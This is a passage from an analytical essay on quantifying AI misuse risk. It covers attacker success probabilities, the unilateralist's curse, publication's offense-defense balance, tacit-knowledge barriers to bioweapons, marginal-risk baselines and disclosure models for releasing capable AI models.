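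*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. In seven, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. All four factors contributed to the increase, and none dominated. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. The exact figures depend heavily on expert judgment and, according to the study, should not be used to make decisions yet.

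For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the risk is the chance that at least one attacker succeeds. That chance rises almost in proportion to the number of attackers while there are few of them, and then levels off. If each attacker independently has a 1% chance of success, cutting their number from ten to five reduces the overall chance from 9.6% to 4.9%, but cutting it from 1,000 to 500 reduces it only from 99.996% to 99.3%. Restricting access therefore helps most early, while few attackers have the capability. Once a thousand have it, defenders would have to reduce each one's chance of success from 1% to about 0.01% to bring the overall chance below 10%.

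Because of this levelling off, the number of users N no longer cancels out of the test for release. In the earlier example, ten attackers among a million users each had a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage, and the expected harm of $1 billion slightly exceeded what the honest users gained. If the damage could happen only once, the expected harm would be $956 million, slightly less than their gain. With ten million users and a hundred attackers, the honest users would gain about $10 billion, and the expected harm would be only $6.3 billion. On this reckoning, a wider release is easier to justify, because the benefits keep growing while the harm cannot exceed $10 billion.

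That conclusion warrants caution because most disasters can happen more than once. Saboteurs can bring down a power grid again after engineers have repaired it, and one pandemic does not rule out another. Human extinction could happen only once, but it would also end the benefits to honest users. For most disasters, the expected number of successful attacks is a better guide to the damage than the chance of at least one, which is more useful for judging whether a disaster is likely to happen at all.

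### When attackers succeed or fail together

The formula for the probability of at least one success holds only if one attacker's failure is no evidence about the next attacker's chances. This is plausible for burglars who each have their own methods, but much less so for people who all use copies of the same document or AI model, because every copy contains the same mistakes.

Suppose a hundred people follow the same recipe for a weapon. There is a 1% chance that the recipe is right and they all succeed, and a 99% chance that it contains a fatal error and they all fail. The expected number of successes is one, the same as if each person had an independent 1% chance. But the chance of at least one success is 1% rather than 63.4%, and if one person succeeds, all hundred do.

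Real cases probably lie in between. If the recipe has a 50% chance of being sound, and a sound recipe gives each attacker a 2% chance of success, the expected number of successes is again one, and the chance of at least one is 43.4%.

A shared flaw therefore helps when the concern is a single catastrophe. For repeatable harms, it leaves the average damage unchanged but makes the damage arrive all at once. A country's emergency services may be able to help one hospital whose computers have stopped working, but not a hundred on the same morning.

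The protection a shared flaw provides may not last, because one skilled attacker can correct the recipe and post it for the other 99.

Victims can share flaws as well. When thousands of companies run the same program, an intruder who finds a way into one has probably found a way into the rest. A repair also works for everyone who installs it, so a single update can sharply reduce every attacker's chance of success at once. Counting attackers as if they were independent misses both effects.

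### One release is enough

Attackers cannot use a secret capability until somebody discovers, steals or releases it. Economic research on voluntary contributions to public goods helps explain how several holders' decisions combine. Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that contributions can combine in ways other than adding up like donations to a charity, which is what economists usually assume.

| Rule | Total supply | Example |
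|---|---|---|
| Summation | x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n | Donations to a charity |
| Weakest link | The smallest x_i | A sea wall that each resident builds along part of the shore |
| Best shot | The largest x_i | Several teams searching for the same vaccine |

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction, describes a range of cases between summation and the weakest-link rule. Hirshleifer ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each one a weight. If every weight is one, the result is summation. If the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero, the result is the weakest-link rule.

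Publication follows the best-shot rule. If nine holders keep a method secret and the tenth posts it online, everyone has it. Restraint therefore follows the weakest-link rule, because the method stays secret only if every holder keeps it secret. Even sharing with a few people can be hard to contain. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that if someone passes the weights of a dangerous AI model to a limited group, authorities might be able to stop further spread, but would find it extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy.

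The best-shot rule is just as powerful for helpful knowledge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that if one state finds and shares methods for keeping advanced AI systems acting as people intend, other states are likely to adopt those methods.

Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by contributing more than the least generous person. A resident who builds a three-metre sea wall will still be flooded if the neighbour's wall is only one metre high. The rule can work rather well when residents care about flooding to a similar degree, because each knows that a gap in their own wall would let the water in. Hirshleifer found that contributions fall less far short of the ideal amount under this rule than when they simply add up. But if one person cares much less than the others, everyone else has reason to do less too. Similarly, an AI company may see little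 point in expensive security if a rival guards an equivalent model poorly.

Accidental leaks fit the weakest-link rule less closely, because every holder's care reduces the risk. Suppose five laboratories each have a 2% chance of leaking a secret in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks it is 9.6%, and if one laboratory eliminated its own risk, the total would fall to 7.8%. But if one of the five has a 50% chance of leaking it, the total is about 54%, and perfect security at the other four would reduce it only to 50%.

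Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, worked out what happens when attackers follow the best-shot rule and defenders follow the weakest-link rule. Their examples include writers of computer viruses, who need only one virus to get through, and a software system that fails if any part of it becomes infected. In the model, each side's chance of winning is its effective effort divided by the two sides' combined effective effort. Let v₁ be what victory is worth to each attacker and v₂ what it is worth to each defender. In the equilibrium that is best for the defenders, one attacker makes an effort of

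v₁²v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)²

while the other attackers do nothing, and every defender makes an effort of

v₁v₂² / (v₁ + v₂)².

Suppose one attacker faces ten defenders, and victory is worth $100 to everyone. The attacker and each defender spend $25, so the defenders spend $250 in total, yet they still lose half the time. If victory is worth only $20 to one of the defenders, that defender will spend no more than $2.78, and the others have no reason to spend more than that either. The attacker then wins at least 83% of the time.

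These results apply only where one breach defeats all the defenders. An extortionist who breaks into one hospital has not broken into the others unless their systems are connected or share a flaw. The attackers in the model also share the prize, which may be true of allied terrorists but not of rival thieves.

Chowdhury and Topolyan point out that the roles can reverse. The agencies looking for a terrorist organization follow the best-shot rule, while the organization trying to stay hidden follows the weakest-link rule, because the police may need to catch only one member to expose the rest. Large conspiracies are fragile for this reason, and a capability that lets one person do the work of ten leaves nine fewer people who might be caught or change their minds.

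### The unilateralist's curse

People who release dangerous information may have good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, but it could also help someone make a terrible weapon. Most of the group want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread widely.

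Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. In their model, N people can each take some action, such as releasing a secret. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each will act only if they believe that the action would do more good than harm. Its true value is V*, but each person sees only an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error. If V* is negative, anyone whose error is large enough in the optimistic direction will act by mistake. If each person has a probability p of making that mistake, independently of the others, the chance that somebody acts is

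P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The formula is the same as for attackers, with holders in place of attackers and errors in place of successes. If each holder has a 5% chance of wrongly favouring release, the chance of a release is 5% with one holder, 22.6% with five and 64.2% with 20.

In the paper's own example, which is less favorable, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of acting is −1. Each person then has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking that the action would do good, so the chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

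The curse can occur without selfishness or a general tendency to be too optimistic. In the model, errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, but pessimists do nothing, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item's value the most. As the number of independent estimates grows, their average tends to get closer to the truth, while the highest estimate tends to get further above it.

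A mistaken release leads to catastrophe only if an attack then succeeds. Suppose a release would arm a hundred independent attackers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. With five holders, the chance of a release is 22.6%, and the chance that at least one attack then succeeds is 63.4%, so the chance of both is about 14%. With 20 holders, it is about 41%.

Like the formula for attackers, the formula for holders overstates the danger when people make the same mistakes. Holders who have read the same evidence and asked the same experts will tend to be wrong together. If they always agree, 20 holders are no more likely than one to release the secret by mistake. The formula can also understate the danger, because real holders may want fame or profit as well as the common good, and a company that earns money from a release has a reason to believe the release is safe.

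The curse does no damage when release would do more good than harm, because only one person needs to recognize this for the release to happen. The problem reverses when any one person can *block* an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If publication required the approval of all five reviewers, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful paper, 22.6% of useful papers would never appear. Giving everyone a veto over publication would therefore lead to too few releases instead of too many.

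### What careful holders could do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the bias toward action. They suggest several ways to achieve this.

The simplest approach is for the holders to share their evidence and discuss it. But they may not know who the other holders are, and telling people about a dangerous discovery to ask their opinion may itself release it.

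The holders could also vote. With five holders and a 5% chance of error each, a majority would wrongly favour release only about 0.1% of the time, compared with a 22.6% chance of a mistaken release if each acted alone. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest holder decide, would reduce that chance to 5%. Holders can obey such a rule without changing their minds about what is best, an attitude Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought".

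It is less clear who should get a vote. People who thought a technology was too dangerous may have chosen not to develop it, so a vote among those who could release it would leave out some of the strongest opponents. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect. Existing laws can settle the matter within a country, but if every country follows its own laws, the most permissive country decides for the rest.

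Holders of a secret who cannot communicate can still consider when their own decision would matter. A holder's decision matters only if everyone else has chosen to stay silent, and their silence is evidence that they think release would do harm. Each holder should therefore require a higher estimate of the value of release before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher for a simple case, in which actions are as likely to be good as bad and their true values vary about as much as the errors in estimating them. A single holder should act on any estimate above zero. With two holders, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, above 1.

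*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* extends this reasoning. In its model, a secret is equally likely to be good or bad to publish, and each holder gets an independent impression that is usually right. If everyone followed their own impression, a rational holder who favoured publication would infer from the others' silence that they had all formed the opposite impression, and would stay silent too. But if everyone reasoned that way, they would all stay silent whatever they thought. A holder who favoured publication could then infer nothing from the others' silence, and would again have reason to publish.

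The solution is for holders with a favorable impression to publish only some of the time. Suppose there are 15 holders, each impression has a 75% chance of being right, and wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly withholding. Each holder who favors publication should then publish about 15% of the time. A harmful secret is then published about 43% of the time, compared with almost 99% if everyone acted on their own impression. Adding more holders barely changes the 43%. However, this caution also means that about 18% of the secrets that should be published are not.

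So if holders are rational enough, the chance of a mistaken release need not approach certainty as their number grows. But a majority vote would still do far better, with an error rate of less than 2% in either direction. Holders also need to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to reason in the same way, which is difficult when the discovery's existence is secret. The evidence on whether people reason like this is mixed. The post cites a study of federal auctions in which firms' bidding was impressively rational, and an experiment with juries in which the theory predicted individuals' behaviour better than the groups' decisions.

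### Whether unilateral action has mostly done good

If unilateral action were generally harmful, history should contain many more regrettable cases than admirable ones. Bostrom and colleagues give one clear example of a bad outcome. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. But they concede that it is "not at all clear" that the principle of conformity would have made history go better overall. Much of what we now regard as progress came from people who defied their contemporaries.

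In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) were more candid about the difficulty. They noted that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes around the Sun, which they called "embarrassing for our argumentation". They also worried that the principle could help groups that are already powerful. For example, everyone else is better off if the bosses of a criminal cartel find it hard to act together.

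The draft offers two explanations for why the curse could be real even if unilateral action has mostly done good. One is that other forces, such as deference to authority, were already holding people back too much, so the curse moved them closer to the right level of boldness. The other is that humanity was lucky, and may in effect have made one long bet on science and innovation that has paid off so far. If the good record was luck, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting too much conformity, removing the curse could make things worse unless that conformity has faded. Bostrom and colleagues think it may have faded in science, which now rewards originality.

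Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that people still lose friends, jobs and funding for disagreeing with those around them, and that finding a better way to do something is hard enough already. Hornbein's examples of admirable unilateral action include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. On this view, a general rule against acting alone would slow progress almost everywhere, and anyone who wants to stop a particular action should explain what harm it would do.

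In a comment on the post, a reader raises a different problem. The model only works if everyone is pursuing the same common good, and in some famous cases they were not. Daniel Ellsberg gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Many of the officials who could have leaked the papers had taken part in what they described, so a vote among those officials would have been a poor test of whether the public should know.

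These are good reasons to reject conformity as a general rule, but they apply less strongly to dangerous capabilities, because neither Schindler nor Tubman gave strangers a new means of attack. Hornbein accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, but thinks that people already understand the harms there and that well-meaning individuals play only a minor part. It is doubtful that people already understand the harms of a new AI model, since even its developers may not know everything it can do.

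Counting good and bad outcomes can also mislead when they differ greatly in size. If 99 releases each do $100 million of good and the hundredth does $20 billion of harm, 99% of the releases were beneficial, but the world is about $10 billion worse off. Rare successes can likewise outweigh frequent failures. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes of unilateral action may have been rarer than its failures but more extreme, which would make them easier to remember.

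Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. Other institutions often catch the mistakes. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of testing will check whether it is safe. Most entrepreneurs are wrong about their ideas, but society gains from letting them try. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, and says future AI combines all three.

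Armstrong adds that the danger is low if a regulator or manufacturer can quickly correct a mistake. A regulator can order a small company to withdraw a harmful product, but may find it much harder to withdraw a large technology company's product that millions of people already use and like.

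## Which knowledge helps attackers, and what else they need

The calculations so far assumed that a person either has a dangerous secret or lacks it, and that everyone who has it is equally likely to do harm. In practice, only some dangerous knowledge fits in a document that its owner can lock away. Most dangerous knowledge is also useless to people without the skill, materials and time to apply it.

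### Data, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. Four of the six forms matter for misuse.

A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence. In 2002 scientists in New York built live poliovirus from scratch, using a sequence that virologists had published about twenty years earlier. Withholding a document works best against this kind of hazard, because nobody can guess thousands of genetic letters in the right order. But anyone with a sample of a virus can sequence it again, so secrecy lasts only while samples are also out of reach.

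An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is using fission to make a bomb, and he adds that just showing something is possible can help others repeat it. After the United States bombed Hiroshima in 1945, every government knew that such a bomb would work. Keeping the blueprints secret could still force other countries to spend years working out the details, but it could not restore their doubt about whether a bomb was possible.

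An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker who learns which ones worry experts has fewer to search through. Bostrom's historical example is *Spycatcher*, the memoir of the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom calls it rather dull, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Withholding a document cannot remove this hazard because the facts are already public, and a conspicuous attempt to suppress them can make it worse.

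A *template hazard* comes from an example that others can imitate. Bostrom mentions bad role models and ways of organising work that one firm can copy from another. A more dangerous case is Vector, a biological weapons laboratory that the Soviet Union set up in the 1970s and staffed with leading virologists who had never worked on weapons. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says they needed about five years to learn the work, even with training from weapons scientists at another Soviet facility. Restricting access to documents would have done little to stop this, because the newcomers learned by working beside experienced weapons scientists.

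### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on that field, and two master's students published their own version of the model to show that holding it back was futile. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks whether the lessons of computer security apply to AI research at all.

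The framework covers only how publication affects deliberate misuse. Other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, need a separate judgment, so a finding that publication helps attackers on balance does not settle whether to publish.

The first step is to determine whether people would get the knowledge without the publication, which is called *counterfactual possession*. Publishing does little extra harm if attackers would discover the knowledge themselves or hear about it from each other. Similarly, warning defenders helps little if they already know.

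The second is the ability to absorb and apply the knowledge. Attackers have to notice the publication, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. A working program leaves out much less than a theoretical paper. Attackers can also use some defensive research for attacks, for example by running their fake articles through a published detector and posting only the ones it doesn't flag.

The last three steps concern how many people will look for a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to spread. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and somebody would have had to change the locks by hand in every building. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing flaws is normal, but locksmiths called him irresponsible.

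The same steps give very different answers for a software flaw and for a virus that nobody can vaccinate against.

| | Flaw in widely used software | Virus with no vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and many people look for them | Less often, because the discovery takes a specialised laboratory |
| Can they apply it? | Often, if someone supplies the code | Only with laboratory skill and materials |
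| Who will look for a defence? | The software's maker and outside programmers | Medical researchers, perhaps for decades |
| Does a defence exist? | Usually, within weeks | Perhaps not |
| What does it cost to spread? | Little, if the software updates itself | A great deal, even if someone finds one |

Telling the maker before the public therefore tends to leave software users safer, although those who never install the update may end up worse off. With the virus, defenders can do little with what they learn. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, and note that the case for publishing improves if scientists can develop a treatment reasonably quickly. Only the second row of the table favours publishing research on the virus, and how strongly depends on how hard the laboratory work is.

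The people who gain most from a publication are those who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the *Goldilocks zone*. To put it in numbers, let a be the chance that a group could apply a finding, and s the chance that it would get the finding anyway. If the two are independent, publication raises the group's chance of having a method it can use by

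a(1 − s).

A group of novices with a 1% chance of applying the finding and no chance of discovering it on its own gains one percentage point. A government laboratory that could almost certainly apply it but has a 95% chance of getting it anyway gains about five points. A trained group with a 50% chance of applying it and a 10% chance of getting it anyway gains 45 points.

Publishing some kinds of knowledge helps a wider range of groups. If only a handful of scientists in the world could have made a discovery, publishing it helps even very capable groups. Publishing a program that does all the work helps novices too. Publishing AI research can help several kinds of groups at once. The scientific insight helps groups that were already close to finding it, the code helps less skilled ones, and the weights help people who could not afford to train the model.

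Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing research helps security less in AI than in computer security, and that a significant fraction of AI publications would do security more harm than good. One reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits instead of code. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. This argument applies better to the text and voice generators of 2020 than to a model that finds software flaws, because programmers can patch those flaws.

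### Skill, materials and time

An economist could object that knowing dangerous knowledge is nonrival doesn't help much in estimating how many people can do harm with it, because each of them also needs *rival complements*, the scarce inputs without which the knowledge is useless.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by their technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. All six are scarce, and even the knowledge is rival in Romer's sense when it exists only in an expert's head. Zhang also found that AI developers' safety policies vary widely in how specifically they describe attackers. One company, Magic, specified a malicious person with the talent of a computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only "terrorists"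 or described no attacker at all. A claim that a model gives attackers little help is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attackers it covers.

The best evidence for the objection comes from biological weapons programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that these programmes needed more than the right information and experts to succeed. Much of what they needed was *tacit knowledge*, know-how that comes from hands-on practice and is hard to put into words. For instance, biologists sometimes say that their cells look happy, and newcomers have to learn what that means by looking at a lot of cells.

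Written instructions can fail for reasons nobody understands. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea about a young Belgian scientist who spent about a year at the New York poliovirus laboratory learning one routine preparation. He eventually succeeded there but could not repeat it at home, possibly because the water was different. Skills also transfer poorly between microbes. Experience with anthrax is not much help with plague, so a group that switches microbes may have to start again. American weapons scientists told her that they needed about two decades to know their agents well enough to use them as weapons.

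A weapons programme's success also depends on how it is organised. It needs several kinds of expert who share what they learn, but secrecy requires its leaders to keep them apart. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that this separation held back both large programmes and small ones, including those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

This evidence is limited because it comes from a few programmes and largely from people's memories of them. Several former weapons scientists first told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that making such a weapon would be easy, then changed their minds as she took them through it stage by stage. This suggests quick expert judgments overstate the danger, although listing everything that could go wrong is likely to make any task seem harder. Governments also wanted dependable military weapons, while a terrorist might settle for less.

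Attackers also need people and equipment, which limits how many of them a method can create. If only 20 teams have both, at most 20 teams can attack with the method, however many people have a copy. But all 20 can use it at once, and most of what they need, such as computers and laboratories, is ordinary and already exists in large numbers for legitimate purposes.

Better knowledge can also reduce the amount of scarce inputs an attack needs. Suppose an attack takes ten person-years of skilled work, and someone publishes a method that cuts this to one. A team of two that would have needed five years now needs six months. The publication saves every other team the same amount of work, and some teams that could never have kept going for five years can now finish.

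### When a model supplies the skill

Unlike a manual, an AI model can suggest why the user's last attempt failed, explain the step in different words, and keep answering questions for as long as the user likes, which is part of what an experienced colleague does. A report from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists replacing once-tacit knowledge among the ways language models could help inexperienced people misuse biology.

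Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that safety assessments rely too much on the tacit-knowledge barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist without formal expertise who made explosives in 2011 through complex chemical syntheses. They also argue that language models can put into words much of what such projects need to succeed.

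The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes learn enough alone. It is weaker evidence about viruses, because living organisms are less predictable than chemicals and one success does not show how many others tried and failed. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, however, notes that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, and that carrying them out is still enormously harder than obtaining them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds in *Bio hazards* that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

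Both sides could be right about different steps of the same task. Imagine a project with nine planning steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and one laboratory step with a 1% chance. The chance that all ten succeed is about 0.13%. A model that made the planning perfect would raise this to 1%, more than seven times as high, but further planning help could not raise it more. If the model also guided the user through the laboratory step well enough to raise that step's chance to 10%, the whole project would have a 10% chance. Experiments are needed to measure how much real models help at each step.

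Work done entirely on a computer has no such laboratory step. If a model can find a flaw, write a program to exploit it and correct its own mistakes, the main rival input an attacker still needs is computing power.

A capable model could also weaken the organisational barrier. One person who directs several copies of a model does not have to recruit specialists, keep them from talking to outsiders or stop them from learning too much about each other's work. For a purely digital attack, this removes most of the conflict between secrecy and teamwork that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in covert programmes. A biological project would still need people to do the laboratory work, unless a machine or a hired laboratory did it.

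### The dispute over the baseline

Any claim about how much a release helps attackers depends on what the release is compared with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for measuring *marginal risk*, the risk that open models add to that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. Their method is to name the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk and defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how people could defend against it, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

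When they applied these six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They also analyzed two cases themselves. Open image models clearly added to the risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt a model to depict a particular person and easily remove its restrictions. The added risk from automated searches for software flaws seemed low, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That second judgment soon became outdated, because by April 2026, as Zhang notes, Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns.

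Marginal risk is the right measure of what one release changes. A model that repeats an encyclopedia article about a disease gives an attacker no uplift, however alarming the article is. Kapoor and colleagues also apply this measure to closed models, whose safeguards sometimes fail, so keeping a model closed is not perfectly safe either. But they say their method is not a complete rule for deciding on releases. It does not weigh risks against benefits or make developers coordinate, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

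Shevlane and Dafoe object to the common argument among researchers that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Other researchers could also choose restraint, so Shevlane and Dafoe want each researcher to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They still take account of what attackers could discover themselves or learn from one another.

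Suppose five laboratories hold the same method. The first publication would do $1 billion of harm and $400 million of good, and later ones would add nothing to either. If each laboratory expects another to publish, each concludes that its own paper would do no harm. All five publish, and the world suffers a net loss of $600 million. Each forecast was correct only because the other laboratories acted on the same forecast. If all five had asked Shevlane and Dafoe's question, they would have kept the method secret.

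The answer changes if one of the five laboratories will certainly publish whatever the others do, because the other four then prevent nothing by staying silent. Marginal risk is the better guide for a single laboratory that cannot influence the rest. People writing rules that all of them will follow do better to consider the field-wide question.

Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. This seems too strict, because nobody can unpublish the earlier papers, and treating them as secret would make harmless work look dangerous. But small additions accumulate. Suppose a company accepts any release that adds no more than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a major attack, given what is already available. Ten such releases could add five points without breaking the rule.

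Later work mostly concerns this problem of a moving baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous AI models already available. Under the second, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets that high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is stricter about open weights, arguing that because nobody can withdraw them, a developer should not justify a new release only by comparing it with its previous one.

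Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Under some of these frameworks, a company may weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. According to Williams and colleagues, this leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. The first two conditions are questionable, and the third is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the rival in such a case, which limits each reduction in safeguards but still allows the least careful developer to lower everyone's standards.

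A forum post titled *Marginal risk is BS* objects more bluntly that "everyone else is doing it" is no excuse for endangering people's lives. The post roughly estimates the marginal risk from one leading developer at a third to a tenth of the total. One reader replied that it could be much smaller. In their example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The reader still called this a terrible scenario and agreed with the post that the calculation ignores the possibility of coordination. Any of the three developers could use the calculation to excuse itself, but their separate contributions add up to less than nine points of the 89%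 risk, and removing the rest would take a joint decision to stop.

Some developers now address the two questions separately. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do regardless of what other developers do. Some of the industry-wide recommendations were unilateral commitments in the previous version.

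## Models of when to release a dangerous capability

Withholding a dangerous capability usually delays its spread instead of preventing it, because attackers can look for a *substitute*, another route to something comparable. A developer therefore has to decide whether to release the capability, when to release it, and who gets it first. Economists studied a similar choice about software flaws long before it came up for AI models.

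### How long to keep a software flaw secret

If a software maker learns of a flaw before the public does, it has a chance to write a patch, but it may delay while attackers find the flaw themselves. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that gives the maker a protected period to write a patch, then publishes the flaw whether or not a patch exists.

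Without outside pressure, a software maker tends to patch later than would be best for society, because its customers bear most of the damage from attacks. The threat of publication gives the maker a stronger reason to patch sooner. The best protected period before publication is long enough for the maker to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry.

Suppose a patch costs the software maker $6.4 million divided by the number of weeks it takes, so a faster patch costs more. While the flaw is secret, attackers who find it themselves do $100,000 of damage a week. Once it is public, attackers do $1 million of damage a week until the patch arrives. The maker bears a quarter of the damage.

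| Protected period | Patch arrives after | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 weeks | $6.3 million |
| 4 weeks | 5.1 weeks | $2.7 million |
| 8 weeks | 8 weeks | $1.6 million |
| Unlimited | 16 weeks | $2.0 million |

A deadline of eight weeks is best, and the maker finishes the patch exactly on time. With a four-week deadline, the maker finishes late because rushing would cost it more than its share of the extra damage. The ideal date depends mainly on how fast the maker can work and how often attackers find the flaw unaided. If attackers did $400,000 of damage a week while the flaw was still secret, society would want the patch in four weeks.

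Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch, by comparing the old program with the new one. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann 2019) finds that disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, attackers might never have found the flaw without the patch, which endangers everyone who does not install it.

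The software industry's norm is to wait about 90 days, sometimes with a 30-day extension, before publishing a flaw. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that this works only while attackers do not already know the flaw, makers patch it before attackers rediscover it, and users install the patch before attackers can use it to work out the flaw. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold. Makers have not become noticeably faster at patching overall. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software makers, gives them 120 days to fix a flaw. In a sample of its cases, *SoK* (2026) found that the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, as one would expect if makers work to the deadline.

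### Four policies and three groups

An AI model that finds software flaws is a harder case than a single flaw. It can find flaws in thousands of programs, so no single maker can repair them all, and attackers may keep using the model for years. Commey considers a developer that already has such a model and must choose among four policies.

| Policy | Who gets the model |
|---|---|
| Controlled access | Users whom the developer can watch and cut off |
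| Defender-first window | Chosen defenders now, and everyone after a delay |
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone now, with built-in refusals that skilled users can remove |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone now, with few refusals |

The choice affects three groups. *Sophisticated adversaries* include state agencies and organised criminals. If the developer refuses them access, they might steal the weights, train a model to imitate the original, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release. *Opportunistic attackers* use whatever is free and easy to use. *Distributed defenders* include hospitals, small companies and the volunteers who maintain free software.

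Under controlled access, adversaries get a substitute at a random time T_S and defenders at a random time T_D. Commey assumes that both times are exponential, so a group's chance of getting a substitute in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has waited. If group i finds substitutes at a rate of λ_i per year, its average wait is 1/λ_i years. The baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. A group's total rate is the sum of its rates for separate routes. For example, adversaries would have a rate of 0.95 if theft contributed 0.20, their own research 0.25 and rivals' releases 0.50.

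Commey ranks the policies by discounted social welfare,

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I.

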